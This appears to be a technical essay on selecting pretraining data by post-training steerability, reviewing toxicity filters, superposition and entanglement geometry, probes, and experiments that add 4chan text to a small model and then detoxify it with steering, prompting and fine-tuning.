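# Choosing pretraining data by how well a model can be steered afterwards

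## Two ways to judge a pretraining corpus

A pretraining corpus is the body of text from which a large language model first learns. Developers gather most of it from the public web and discard much of it before training, including duplicates, spam, and often text they consider toxic or dangerous. They remove harmful text because they expect a model trained on a cleaner corpus to behave better. After pretraining, developers train the model further, and they can correct it again while it runs, so most people never use the model as pretraining left it. One can therefore judge a corpus by how the model behaves straight after pretraining or by how well its developer can get it to behave in the end, and a corpus that does well on one test may not do well on the other.

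### From raw text to finished model

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the model reads a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, styles and a fair amount of reasoning. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining Beam, the company's first model with downloadable weights, on 23.8 trillion tokens.

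The standard metric for this stage is cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p over the tokens of a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, which is better than the loss of 3.0 it would have at one in twenty. Loss is easy to compute and tracks general ability fairly well, so researchers also use it to estimate how much a safety measure reduces ability.

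Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as in an exam paper. Post-training turns it into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on requests paired with good answers. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers in which a rater preferred one, and reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts, scored by an automatic judge. A developer can also correct the model's behaviour without changing its weights, either by putting standing instructions in the prompt or by activation steering, which shifts the model's internal activations along a chosen direction while it generates text. Below, "intervention" refers to any of these methods.

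### How filters work

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) reviews 55 technical reports on English-language models and sorts the methods for keeping harmful text out of a corpus into eight groups. Several of these select text by source, such as using only Wikipedia and books, using only pages that Reddit users upvoted, or banning a list of web addresses. The methods most relevant here examine the text itself.

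A blocklist filter drops any sentence or page that contains a word on its list. The best-studied list, named after the stock-photo company Shutterstock, consists largely of sexual vocabulary. C4, a widely used cleaned copy of web text, was filtered with it. Such a filter ignores context, so it can drop a page of sex education as well as pornography.

A classifier is a small model, trained on examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless, that scores each new text. The developer must then pick a threshold for removing text. Stranisci and Hardmeier dropped sentences that scored 0.8 or more when they tested two such classifiers. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a multilingual model of the same name, instead describes removing a fixed share, the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages. Because a fixed share ignores how much abuse each language contains,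 it takes harmless text from a language with little abuse and leaves abuse behind in a language with a lot. With a fixed score, the developer removes a larger share of a crawl that contains more harmful text.

Any threshold produces false positives (harmless text that the filter removes) and false negatives (harmful text that it keeps). Because harmful text is rare, even a good classifier produces many false positives. In a hypothetical crawl of one million pages, 40,000 are toxic. A classifier that catches 80% of the toxic pages and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would remove 32,000 toxic pages and 19,200 harmless ones, and leave 8,000 toxic pages in.

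A toxic share of 4% is realistic for a web corpus. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to label three million web pages. The toxic share was 4.1% in Common Crawl, the public web archive that many corpora are drawn from, and 2.1% and 3.9% in the cleaned corpora C4 and FineWeb. They counted separately the pages that merely discuss a harmful subject, such as news of a riot or advice on preventing suicide. These made up 10.6% of FineWeb, nearly three times the toxic share, so a filter that reacts to the subject will mostly flag pages that aren't toxic. Perspective API, a common toxicity classifier, found only about half of the toxic pages in their hand-labelled test set. Their own classifier found about 81% of the toxic pages in a different test set, labelled by GPT-4o, but only 44% of the pages with hateful or violent content. Most of its false alarms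 were pages that reported a hateful act without endorsing it.

Quality filters, which keep text that resembles some respectable source, are no substitute for harm filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained a quality filter to prefer text like Wikipedia's. It removed 15% of all sentences but only about 10% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. Harm filters also disagree with each other. One toxicity classifier flagged just over a third of the sentences that another had flagged.

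Most filters act on sentences or whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter single tokens instead, which can leave the rest of the document intact.

### What filters wrongly remove and wrongly keep

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audits four filters on Common Crawl sentences that mention a person's gender or origin. Two are blocklists (the Shutterstock list and HateBase, a list of slurs) and two are classifiers (one from the open corpus Dolma, and HateBERT). Two annotators read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. For instance, the Dolma classifier flagged a sentence about scraping a wart to examine it.

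That percentage does not estimate how much of a real corpus filters wrongly remove. The researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, and the annotators were two linguistics students whose agreement with each other was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.46, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Still, the percentage makes it hard to believe that false positives are negligible.

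The filters also remove mentions of some groups more often than others. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the Shutterstock list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The figures were 61.4% for women, 47.3% for men and 99.3% for Central Americans. Among the four pretraining filters, this unevenness comes mainly from the Shutterstock list, although Stranisci and colleagues present it as a pattern across systems. The Dolma classifier flagged 8.1% of the Central American sentences and HateBERT flagged 0.4%, while HateBase flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones.

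To see what the filters had missed, the researchers took 257,210 sentences that none of the four had flagged and ran them through three guardrail models, which companies use to screen chatbot inputs and outputs. Each guardrail flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 sentences as unsafe. Many of those flags concerned privacy, copyright or weapons, which the filters weren't designed to catch. But one guardrail also flagged 2,948 sentences for toxicity and demeaning representation, which the filters were designed to catch. This half of the audit is weaker, since the annotators would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. Still, a filtered corpus contains some harmful text and has lost some harmless text, and which text it has lost depends on the particular list or classifier.

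### The two criteria

Write D for a corpus, M_D for the base model that learns from it, and H for a measure of harm, such as the share of test prompts to which a model responds with toxic text. The usual argument for filtering rests on the first criterion:

Choose the corpus D with the smallest H(M_D).

The second criterion comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, who proposed treating pretraining and post-training as one system, and whose test case was a small model trained partly on posts from the forum 4chan. Write a for an intervention, a(M_D) for the model after it, and L for cross-entropy loss. In symbols, their proposal amounts to this:

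One way to choose a pretraining corpus is to pick the corpus D with the smallest H(a(M_D)), where a is the best intervention available for that corpus, subject to L(a(M_D)) − L(M_D) ≤ ε.

The limit ε is the most ability that the developer will give up. Without this limit, the criterion would be useless, because a developer can reduce any model's toxicity to zero by making it print nothing.

The criteria can rank two corpora differently, as this example with invented numbers shows. Only corpus A has gone through a toxicity filter. The developer trains a model on each corpus and tries a mild and a strong version of the same intervention on both models.

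| Intervention | Corpus A: harmful replies | Corpus A: rise in loss | Corpus B: harmful replies | Corpus B: rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| Mild | 9% | 0.03 | 6% | 0.04 |
| Strong | 3% | 0.15 | 5% | 0.12 |

A wins by the first criterion, 12% to 20%. If the developer accepts a rise in loss of at most 0.05, only the mild intervention qualifies, and B wins, 6% to 9%. If the limit is 0.20, the strong intervention also qualifies, and A wins again, 3% to 5%. Which corpus is more steerable therefore depends on the limit, and a result at one limit may not hold at another.

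The second criterion can favour a different corpus from the first only if the text in a corpus affects how well interventions work, which is an empirical question. If every intervention cut harm by the same fraction whatever the corpus, for instance by halving 12% to 6% and 20% to 10%, both criteria would always rank the corpora in the same order, and the second would just take more work to apply.

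The formula measures how much ability each model loses relative to its own starting point, so it misses any ability that filtering had already removed. That earlier loss may not be negligible. Longpre and colleagues, whose work Li and colleagues set out to extend, found that toxicity filtering lowered performance on most kinds of question answering. A developer who cares about this loss could instead require every finished model to meet the same minimum level of ability.

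### Why the choice arises now

Li and colleagues motivate their proposal by remarking that people use fewer and fewer base models "straight out of the box". They give no usage figures, but the way companies now spend their effort is consistent with this. For Beam's reinforcement learning, Reflection AI used 10,500 processors over four weeks and generated more than 100 million practice attempts. It also put a second copy of the pretrained model through separate safety training and merged the results into the final model. The company's reported safety results are for that final model, which, averaged over the company's tests, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

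Reflection AI's main test for pretraining data applied neither criterion. The company selected data for the base model's ability, and also filtered it for safety. It tried each proposed change on a series of small models, worked out how much computing power the old recipe would have needed to reach the same loss, and divided that by the power the changed recipe used. A ratio reliably above 1 counted in the change's favour, provided that training stayed stable and other test results did not suffer. The company collected some feedback on how the pretraining recipe affected later stages, but it gave most weight to the base model's loss, and the rule has no separate term for harm.

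That safety filtering was fairly modest. Reflection AI removed sexually explicit and similar "not safe for work" content, scrubbed sensitive personal information, and deferred detectors for individual harms to future models. It removed far more text for other reasons. Excluding pages in other languages, the company began with 111 trillion tokens of web text. Removing near-duplicates reduced this to 53 trillion, hand-written quality rules to 19.5 trillion, and quality classifiers to 9.7 trillion. The company wrote its own rules because a standard set, at the usual thresholds, would have discarded 80–88% of the tokens in the mathematical, scientific and programming web text that it ended up using.

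Other developers disclose less. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the text as "filtered for quality and safety". The company lists measures it may use against illegal content, including keyword rules, classifiers, and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. It gives no thresholds or amounts, which is typical. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that reports have grown vaguer about filtering over the years, and they list ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, whose reports mention no strategy against harmful text. An outsider usually cannot tell what a company removed or whether it checked the effect on the finished model.

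A developer has to keep illegal material out of the corpus whatever the effect on steerability. Whether to filter out toxic but legal text is less clear. Routine filtering rests partly on the assumption that a model loses nothing by it, which looks less safe than it did. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares models trained on raw Common Crawl text with models trained on filtered versions, some of which kept as little as 13% of the data. The raw text gave the lowest loss once both the model and the training run were large enough. This evidence is limited, because the filters selected for quality, the largest model mentioned had only about a billion parameters (tiny by current standards), and loss doesn't measure harm.

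The second criterion also takes much more work to apply. Both criteria require pretraining one model on each candidate corpus, but the first then requires only a test of each model's output, while the second requires a search over interventions for each model.

### Traits, knowledge and public weights

Developers filter pretraining data for both traits and knowledge. Toxicity is a trait, a way of writing, while how to grow a dangerous virus is knowledge. A blocklist of slurs or a toxicity classifier can catch an abusive forum post that contains no virology, but it will tend to let a laboratory protocol through because the protocol's language is polite. Developers who want to remove the knowledge need a separate filter, such as the classifier that Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* to remove information about chemical, biological,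 radiological and nuclear weapons.

Traits and knowledge also differ in what counts as success after pretraining. With a trait such as abusiveness, the aim is for the model not to write that way, and a model with a clear internal representation of abuse may be easier to steer away from it. But a model that declines to share knowledge still has it. Despite its refusals, Beam scored 61% on a test of laboratory methods for human pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. That was the highest score among the 13 open models compared, and a score of 31% beats the median expert. Reflection AI nonetheless rated the risk as limited because comparable models are already available.

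How much such a gap matters depends on who holds the weights. When a developer serves a model from its own computers, users only send requests and receive replies, so the developer's instructions, steering and output filters stay in place. Anybody can download an open-weight model, delete the instructions, switch off the steering, and train the model further. The relevant harm is then H(u(a(M_D))), where u is any change the user chooses to make, and a low H(a(M_D)) gives little protection if a u that takes little effort can undo it. Tamper resistance is the amount of further training that u requires. It is the main reason *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) filtered dangerous knowledge out of the corpus, since a user who removes the model's refusals still has to teach it what it never learned.

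## How the amount of text about a trait shapes its internal representation

Toxic text in a corpus can make a model more steerable only if it changes something inside the model that interventions act on. Li and colleagues suggest this may be the overlap between the model's internal representation of toxicity and those of unrelated concepts. They argue that when a model has seen little toxic text, these representations overlap, so suppressing toxicity also damages other abilities. More toxic text would reduce the overlap, so suppression would do less damage. The geometry behind this argument is standard mathematics, but Li and colleagues measured the overlap only in a toy network and relied on indirect evidence for language models.

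### Concepts as directions

For every token it processes, each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, its activations. A list of M numbers is a point in M-dimensional space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, start from the hypothesis that each concept corresponds to a direction in this space, and that a network represents several concepts at once by adding their directions:

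h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

Here h stands for the activations, w₁ for the direction of the first concept, and x₁ for how strongly that concept is present. The best-known support comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each represent one word. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives roughly the numbers for "queen".

If the hypothesis holds, a linear probe (a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations) can detect a concept, and subtracting a multiple of the concept's direction from the activations should make the model express the concept less. Li and colleagues use a steering method called inference-time intervention (ITI), which does this in selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another.

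### More concepts than dimensions

A space with M dimensions can hold at most M directions at right angles to each other, and a language model presumably needs far more concepts than that. Elhage and colleagues studied this problem by training tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the networks represented the two most important ones with a dimension each and discarded the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks kept all five and spread their directions out like the points of a pentagon. The researchers call it superposition when a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Superposition works because rare features seldom occur together and the network can filter out small errors.

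When the directions for two traits are not at right angles, steering along one also shifts the model's activations along the other, a side effect called interference. Suppose the directions for toxicity and informality have length 1 and a dot product of 0.6 (the cosine of the angle between them). Subtracting 5 units along the toxicity direction also lowers the activation's component along the informality direction by 3 units. If the directions were at right angles, that component would not change.

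How often a feature occurs affects how far its direction is from those of other features. Elhage and colleagues varied the frequency of one feature in the pentagon. When it became more common, the other four directions moved away from it. When it became rarer, they moved closer, and once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best arrangement no longer represented it. This is the clearest theoretical reason to expect that filtering out toxic text would leave toxicity with a direction close to those of other features, or no direction at all.

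Those five features occurred independently of each other, unlike concepts in real text. Elhage and colleagues also found that networks put features that tend to occur together at right angles where there is room, and side by side where there isn't. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the words that occur together in internet text. They conclude that related words can form clusters when the data is realistic, so the usual picture of overlap as a nuisance for the network to minimise is incomplete. This complicates the case for adding toxic text, because abuse often occurs alongside mentions of the groups it targets. Adding a forum full of both might increase the overlap between the two concepts instead of reducing it.

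### Entanglement and the Welch bound

Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

E(i) = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

where v_i is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1. A value of 0 means that the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it coincides with another one or is its exact opposite. They use the absolute value because opposite directions interfere too: pushing one concept down pushes the other up. The measure considers only the closest neighbour, so it misses damage that adds up over many small overlaps.

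Some entanglement is unavoidable when concepts outnumber dimensions. For N directions in M dimensions, with N larger than M, the Welch bound gives a minimum for the worst pair:

max |v_i · v_j| ≥ √((N − M) / (M(N − 1)))

The toy network of Li and colleagues has 12 features and 4 dimensions, so the lower bound on the worst overlap is √(8/44), or about 0.43. No arrangement of 12 directions in 4 dimensions reaches this bound, but one comes close, with a worst overlap of 0.5.

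Li and colleagues treat 0.43 as a minimum for the average entanglement. However, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the Welch bound sets a minimum only for the pair with the largest overlap. The error matters little here because the survey also gives a minimum for the sum of all squared overlaps, which implies that the root mean square of the 12 entanglement values is at least 0.43.

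A single concept has no such minimum. One feature could be at right angles to all the others, with an entanglement of 0, but the other 11 would then have to share three dimensions, and their worst overlap would rise to at least √(8/30), or about 0.52. Making toxicity less entangled can therefore make other concepts harder to steer.

The bound is much weaker in a real language model. Activations in Li and colleagues' larger model have 1,024 dimensions. Even with 100,000 concepts, the worst pair would need to overlap by only about 0.03, or 0.12 within a single 64-dimensional attention head. If toxicity is badly entangled in such a model, lack of space alone does not explain it, so the cause would have to lie in how the model learned.

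### The toy experiment

To test whether scarce data causes entanglement, Li and colleagues generated training text with three cyclic Markov chains, which are rules for running through a set of tokens in a loop. The chains used the same four tokens but had different rules for which token came next. Each chain produced four distinct sequences, and they treated these 12 sequences as the features.

They then trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. It had four layers and passed only four numbers per token from each layer to the next. One chain supplied less text than the other two, and they varied how much less. For each mixture, they trained ten networks from different random starting points. They took each feature's direction from the weights of linear probes, averaged over the possible last tokens.

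Features from the two common chains had an entanglement of around 0.8. Entanglement started out higher for features from the rare chain, but it fell sharply as that chain supplied more text and approached the level of the others.

This supports the claim that scarcity makes a feature more entangled. But the rare features' entanglement fell only towards that of the common ones, not below it, so the experiment gives no reason to expect a benefit from making a trait more common than comparable concepts. Even the common features were far more entangled than the geometry requires, at 0.8 when 0.5 was achievable, so training did not produce anything close to the best arrangement. The chains also differed only in their rules and frequency, whereas text from a forum such as 4chan differs from other text in topics, slang and format as well as toxicity.

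### Toxicity in a billion-parameter model

Li and colleagues next trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. They used the same amount of text from C4, a cleaned web corpus, for every version and added 4chan posts in steps up to 25%. They compared the 0% and 25% versions to find out how the models represented toxicity.

The experiment used 8,960 texts from ToxiGen, a collection of harmless and toxic statements about demographic groups, which people had rated for toxicity. For each attention head, a linear probe was trained on the activations at the last token of four fifths of the texts and tested on the rest. Average accuracy was higher in the model trained with 4chan text (p = 0.0002). The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.67 to 1.18, presumably in percentage points.

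The average gain of about one point is small, but ITI changes only the heads whose probes are most accurate, in this case 30 of the model's 384. Li and colleagues found that the 4chan model had more heads at the top of the accuracy range, which they interpret as more heads specialising in toxicity. A few much better heads could help steering more than a slight improvement across all heads.

The researchers trained only two models on each mixture, so the p-value can't be used to estimate how much the gap would vary across training runs. The comparison also leaves out the mixture with 10% 4chan text, where steering worked best. Steering worked less well beyond 10%, so whatever the probes detected at 25% cannot by itself explain how steerable a model is.

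In a second test, Li and colleagues compared the toxicity direction with the model's vocabulary. They trained new probes on a different set of labelled comments and used the one from the most accurate layer. They then listed the 50 tokens whose output vectors, which the model uses to turn activations into next-token probabilities, were closest to the probe's direction. By their count, about 6 of the 50 were toxic for the model trained on C4 alone and about 11 for the model trained with 4chan text.

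This is weak evidence, because a difference between 6 and 11 out of 50 would arise by chance nearly one time in five if the tokens were independent draws. The count also depends on what one considers toxic. The 4chan model's list includes "stupid" and "mock", but also "Jew" and "Jews", and the C4 model's list includes "hate" and "fool", but also "Gay". Most of the other entries are word fragments or have no obvious link to abuse. The group names suggest that both directions partly track who a text is about, and this overlap could cause side effects when a developer steers against toxicity.

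### From reading a concept to steering it

Higher probe accuracy does not imply lower entanglement. If the directions of two concepts, A and B, overlap by 0.8 in a plane, a probe can read along a line at right angles to B, where B has no effect, and detect A perfectly if there is no noise. Subtracting A's direction will still disturb B. Li and colleagues conclude that toxic data gives toxicity a less entangled representation in Olmo-1B, but in that model they measured how well probes could detect toxicity.

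Other research suggests that better separation correlates with better steering, though perhaps for a different reason. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested six models on 38 datasets covering personas, truthfulness and safety. Each dataset paired answers that showed a behaviour with answers that did not. They measured separation as the squared distance between the two groups' average activations, divided by the spread within the groups. The correlation between separation and steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across the models.

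They then built artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of the concept. Separation correlated strongly with how well the estimated steering direction matched the true one (a rank correlation of 0.91), but not with the largest overlap between any two directions in the set (−0.01). On this account, clear separation helps because the developer can estimate the steering direction more accurately. That would still be a reason to want more toxic text, but Li and colleagues give a different one.

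The result does not rule out their explanation, either. Bhattarai and Alhanai varied the worst overlap in the whole set, not the overlap of the concept they were steering. They also measured how strongly steering shifted the model's choice between two answers, but did not check whether steering damaged the model's writing, which is the effect entanglement should have.

The findings also depend on how researchers measure separation. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative examples lay clearly apart along the steering direction. Yet even for a behaviour that steered badly, a trained classifier could find a direction that almost completely separated the examples. Classifier accuracy alone can miss the difference between behaviours that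 steer well and badly, because it stops rising once the two groups no longer overlap, however narrow the gap. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relation between steering quality and the size of the activation difference. These results may conflict because the 2025 study used the raw difference, while Braun, like Bhattarai and Alhanai, took the spread of the examples into account.

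A concept can also be easy to detect at a layer where steering it has no effect. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained probes on the 26-layer model Gemma-2-2B. The probes were more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect. A better predictor of steering's effect was whether the model's own output step, applied directly to a layer's activations, already produced the right token. Across 24 simple concepts and five models, the rank correlation between this measure and the effect of steering was 0.86 to 0.91. Billa's tasks had one-word answers, such as naming the continent a country is in, so the result may not carry over to a diffuse trait like toxicity. If it does, the list of nearest tokens, though the weaker of the two results, is more relevant to steering than the probe accuracies because, like Billa's measure, it compares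 a direction with the model's output vectors.

A model also doesn't necessarily use the information that a probe can find in it. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, gave six base models and their post-trained versions German texts and asked whether a human or an AI had written them. Probes separated the two kinds of text well in every model, but the models' answers were often close to chance or worse. On newspaper articles, the median probe scored 2.66 on a scale where 0 is chance, while the post-trained version of Qwen3 8B scored −1.01, so it tended to rate human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts. Simple classifiers that counted words did as well as the probes or better, so a successful probe may reflect little more than vocabulary. A toxicity probe could likewise succeed by detecting slurs.

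Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a concept inside a network. Showing that a probe can recover the concept supports a claim near the bottom of the scale. Showing that the network uses it requires changing the activations and observing the behaviour. Another result from Li and colleagues suggests that their models could use what they had learned about toxicity. When they asked the models directly whether a text was toxic, accuracy rose steadily with the share of 4chan text. This result does not by itself show that the models were easier to steer away from toxicity.

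### Frequency and linear structure in factual knowledge

The best evidence that frequency matters in full-sized training runs concerns facts. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 25 kinds of factual relation, such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they tested whether a single linear formula could replace the many layers of computation that lead from the subject ("France") to the answer ("Paris"). They also used the formula to edit the model's representation of the subject, and counted how often the model then gave the intended answer. This count was their main measure, and unlike probe accuracy, it measures control over the model's answers.

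This success rate correlated strongly (r = 0.82) with how often the subject and the answer appeared together in the pretraining data. It was consistently above 90% once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J (6 billion parameters), and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. The OLMo developers published checkpoints from different stages of training, and in their models it didn't matter when during pretraining the count was reached. Larger models may need fewer examples, though three models are too few to tell.

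Merullo and colleagues observed frequencies without changing them, so common relations might be easier to represent for some other reason. Frequency is also not the only factor. When given a few examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but editing worked only 44% of the time. These pairs had appeared together only about 21 times on average. The model evidently stored many of these facts in a form that the linear formula did not capture.

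It is unclear how far this carries over to toxicity. A fact links two specific terms, while toxicity takes many forms, and the researchers left relations other than facts for later work. If thresholds of a few thousand examples did apply to traits, the C4-only model should already have passed them. Mendu and colleagues rated 2.1% of C4 pages as toxic. If those pages are of typical length, that model's 20-billion-token corpus would include roughly 400 million tokens from toxic pages. Something else, such as more extreme or more varied abuse, would then have to explain any benefit from adding billions of tokens of 4chan text.

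## Adding toxic text and then detoxifying the model

Li and colleagues tested whether toxic text makes a model easier to correct by training models on different amounts of text from 4chan, applying the same interventions to each, and comparing the results. A model trained with 10% 4chan text produced more toxic text than a model trained without it before any intervention, but less after every intervention they tried on both models. The size of the advantage depends on the test, the intervention, and how much general ability a developer will give up.

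### The training runs

Li and colleagues prepared six mixtures, each with the same amount of C4, about 20 billion tokens. The share of 4chan text rose from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. Because the amount of C4 was fixed, a shortage of clean text cannot explain any harm to the models trained on toxic data, but those models also trained for longer. The researchers trained two models on each mixture from different random starting points.

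Li and colleagues call their model Olmo-1B, but the dimensions they report don't match the published model of that name. They describe 24 layers and activations with 1,024 dimensions, which would give a standard transformer fewer than half a billion parameters. *OLMo* (2024) lists 16 layers and 2,048 dimensions for the one-billion-parameter version, which was trained on two trillion tokens, roughly 80 to 100 times as many as theirs.

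The posts came from a dataset described in *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020). It holds 134.5 million posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, made between June 2016 and November 2019. Li and colleagues treat this text as almost completely toxic, but when Papasavva and colleagues scored the posts with Perspective API, only 37% had a toxicity score above 0.5. Much of the rest is political argument, slang and reactions to the news. C4 also contains some toxic text, so the experiment compares ordinary web text with ordinary web text plus posts from a very abusive forum.

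The 4chan text had little effect on the base models' general ability. Li and colleagues compared checkpoints trained on the same number of tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing would score 25%, accuracy was 31.2% with no 4chan text, 32.1% with 10%, 32.8% with 20% and 31.4% with 25%. The average over eight other tests stayed between 51% and 52%. These differences are too small to show that toxic text helps general ability, but they make a large loss unlikely at this scale.

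### How inference-time intervention works

The experiment's main method, inference-time intervention, comes from earlier work by the same first author. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Inference-Time Intervention* to make models more truthful. They had noticed that probes on LLaMA-7B's activations could often distinguish true answers from false ones, even though the model itself frequently gave false answers. Shifting the activations of Alpaca, a supervised fine-tuned version of LLaMA, raised its share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%.

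To reduce toxicity with this method, a developer trains a toxicity probe on each attention head, then intervenes only on the heads with the most accurate probes (30 in this experiment). Leaving the other heads unchanged should limit the damage to unrelated abilities.

Each selected head needs a direction that separates toxic from harmless text. This can be the direction of the probe's weights, or the line from the average activation for toxic texts to the average for harmless ones. While the model generates text, the software changes the output z of each selected head at every token:

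z′ = z + ασθ

Here θ is the direction, scaled to length 1 and pointing towards harmless text, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and α is the strength of the intervention. Multiplying by σ makes the shift proportional to how much each head's activations vary along the direction. With α = 4, a head with σ = 0.5 moves by 2, and one with σ = 0.1 moves by 0.4.

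Li and colleagues used strengths of 4, 8 and 12, which they call weak, medium and strong. Even the weak setting is large, because few texts would naturally produce an activation four standard deviations from the average. Stronger steering generally makes a model worse in other ways. In the work on truthfulness, it made answers less helpful beyond a certain point, so any comparison of steered models has to measure what the steering damaged.

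### Results at the same settings

Li and colleagues sampled 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts. ToxiGen's toxic statements target 13 demographic groups, while Real Toxicity Prompts contains unfinished sentences designed to draw toxic continuations from GPT-2, an older model. Perspective API rated the models' continuations from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more toxicity. The researchers measured the damage to general ability by computing cross-entropy loss on ordinary web text.

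Besides steering, they tried supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO), and a standing instruction to keep all output respectful, unbiased and free from toxic content. In the table, "RTP" stands for Real Toxicity Prompts.

| Intervention | C4 only: ToxiGen | C4 only: RTP | C4 only: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RTP | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
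| Prompting | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 | 37.62 | 25.78 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |

Adding 4chan text raised the base model's toxicity on both tests, so a developer who compared only base models would choose the clean corpus. After weak steering, however, the 10% model was less toxic than the clean model on both tests. Steering lowered the ToxiGen score by about 5 points in the clean model and by 33 points in the 10% model, and it raised the loss of each by 0.03. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the steered 10% model scored almost 5 points lower than the steered clean model.

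Prompting gave the 10% model a smaller lead over the clean model on ToxiGen than weak steering did, but a slightly larger one on Real Toxicity Prompts, and it had almost no downside. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the instruction nearly halved the 10% model's score but had no real effect on the clean model's. With weak steering, the 10% model also scored lower on both tests than models trained with two methods that label text for toxicity during pretraining. On 200 adversarial prompts, strong steering limited harmful completions to 38.5% in the 10% model and 46% in the clean model, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in eight.

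If a user downloads the 10% model and switches off the steering, it is more toxic than the unsteered clean model by 8 points on ToxiGen and 15 on Real Toxicity Prompts.

### Comparison at equal loss

Comparing the two models at the same steering strength favours the 10% model, because its loss rose more at the medium and strong settings. Medium steering raised its loss by 0.23, compared with 0.12 for the clean model, and strong steering raised it by 0.61, compared with 0.28. Strong steering took the 10% model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23, which means that the probability it typically gives the correct next token fell from about 7% to about 4%. The 10% model therefore reached its ToxiGen score of 2.63 while becoming considerably worse at predicting ordinary text.

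A fairer comparison is between the 10% model under medium steering and the clean model under strong steering, because their losses are similar (2.85 and 2.88). The 10% model is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 versus 19.82) but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.28 versus 13.33).

Straight-line interpolation between the measured settings gives a rough comparison at other levels of loss:

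| Loss after steering | C4 only: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | C4 only: RTP | 10% 4chan: RTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.65 | 34.5 | 16.3 | 23.8 | 20.1 |
| 2.72 | 28.3 | 13.4 | 20.4 | 18.1 |
| 2.85 | 21.4 | 8.2 | 14.7 | 14.3 |

On ToxiGen, the 10% model leads by at least 13 points throughout. On Real Toxicity Prompts, its lead shrinks from about 4 points to almost nothing as the acceptable loss of ability grows. For a developer who relies on steering, the case for adding 4chan text is therefore strongest when they can accept only a small loss of ability.

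The two tests may disagree because of how the researchers found the directions. They trained their probes for attention heads on ToxiGen texts and probably used the same probes for steering. If so, the ToxiGen results come from the same kind of text that defined the directions, and Real Toxicity Prompts, where the advantage is smaller, would be the better guide to how steering works on other text.

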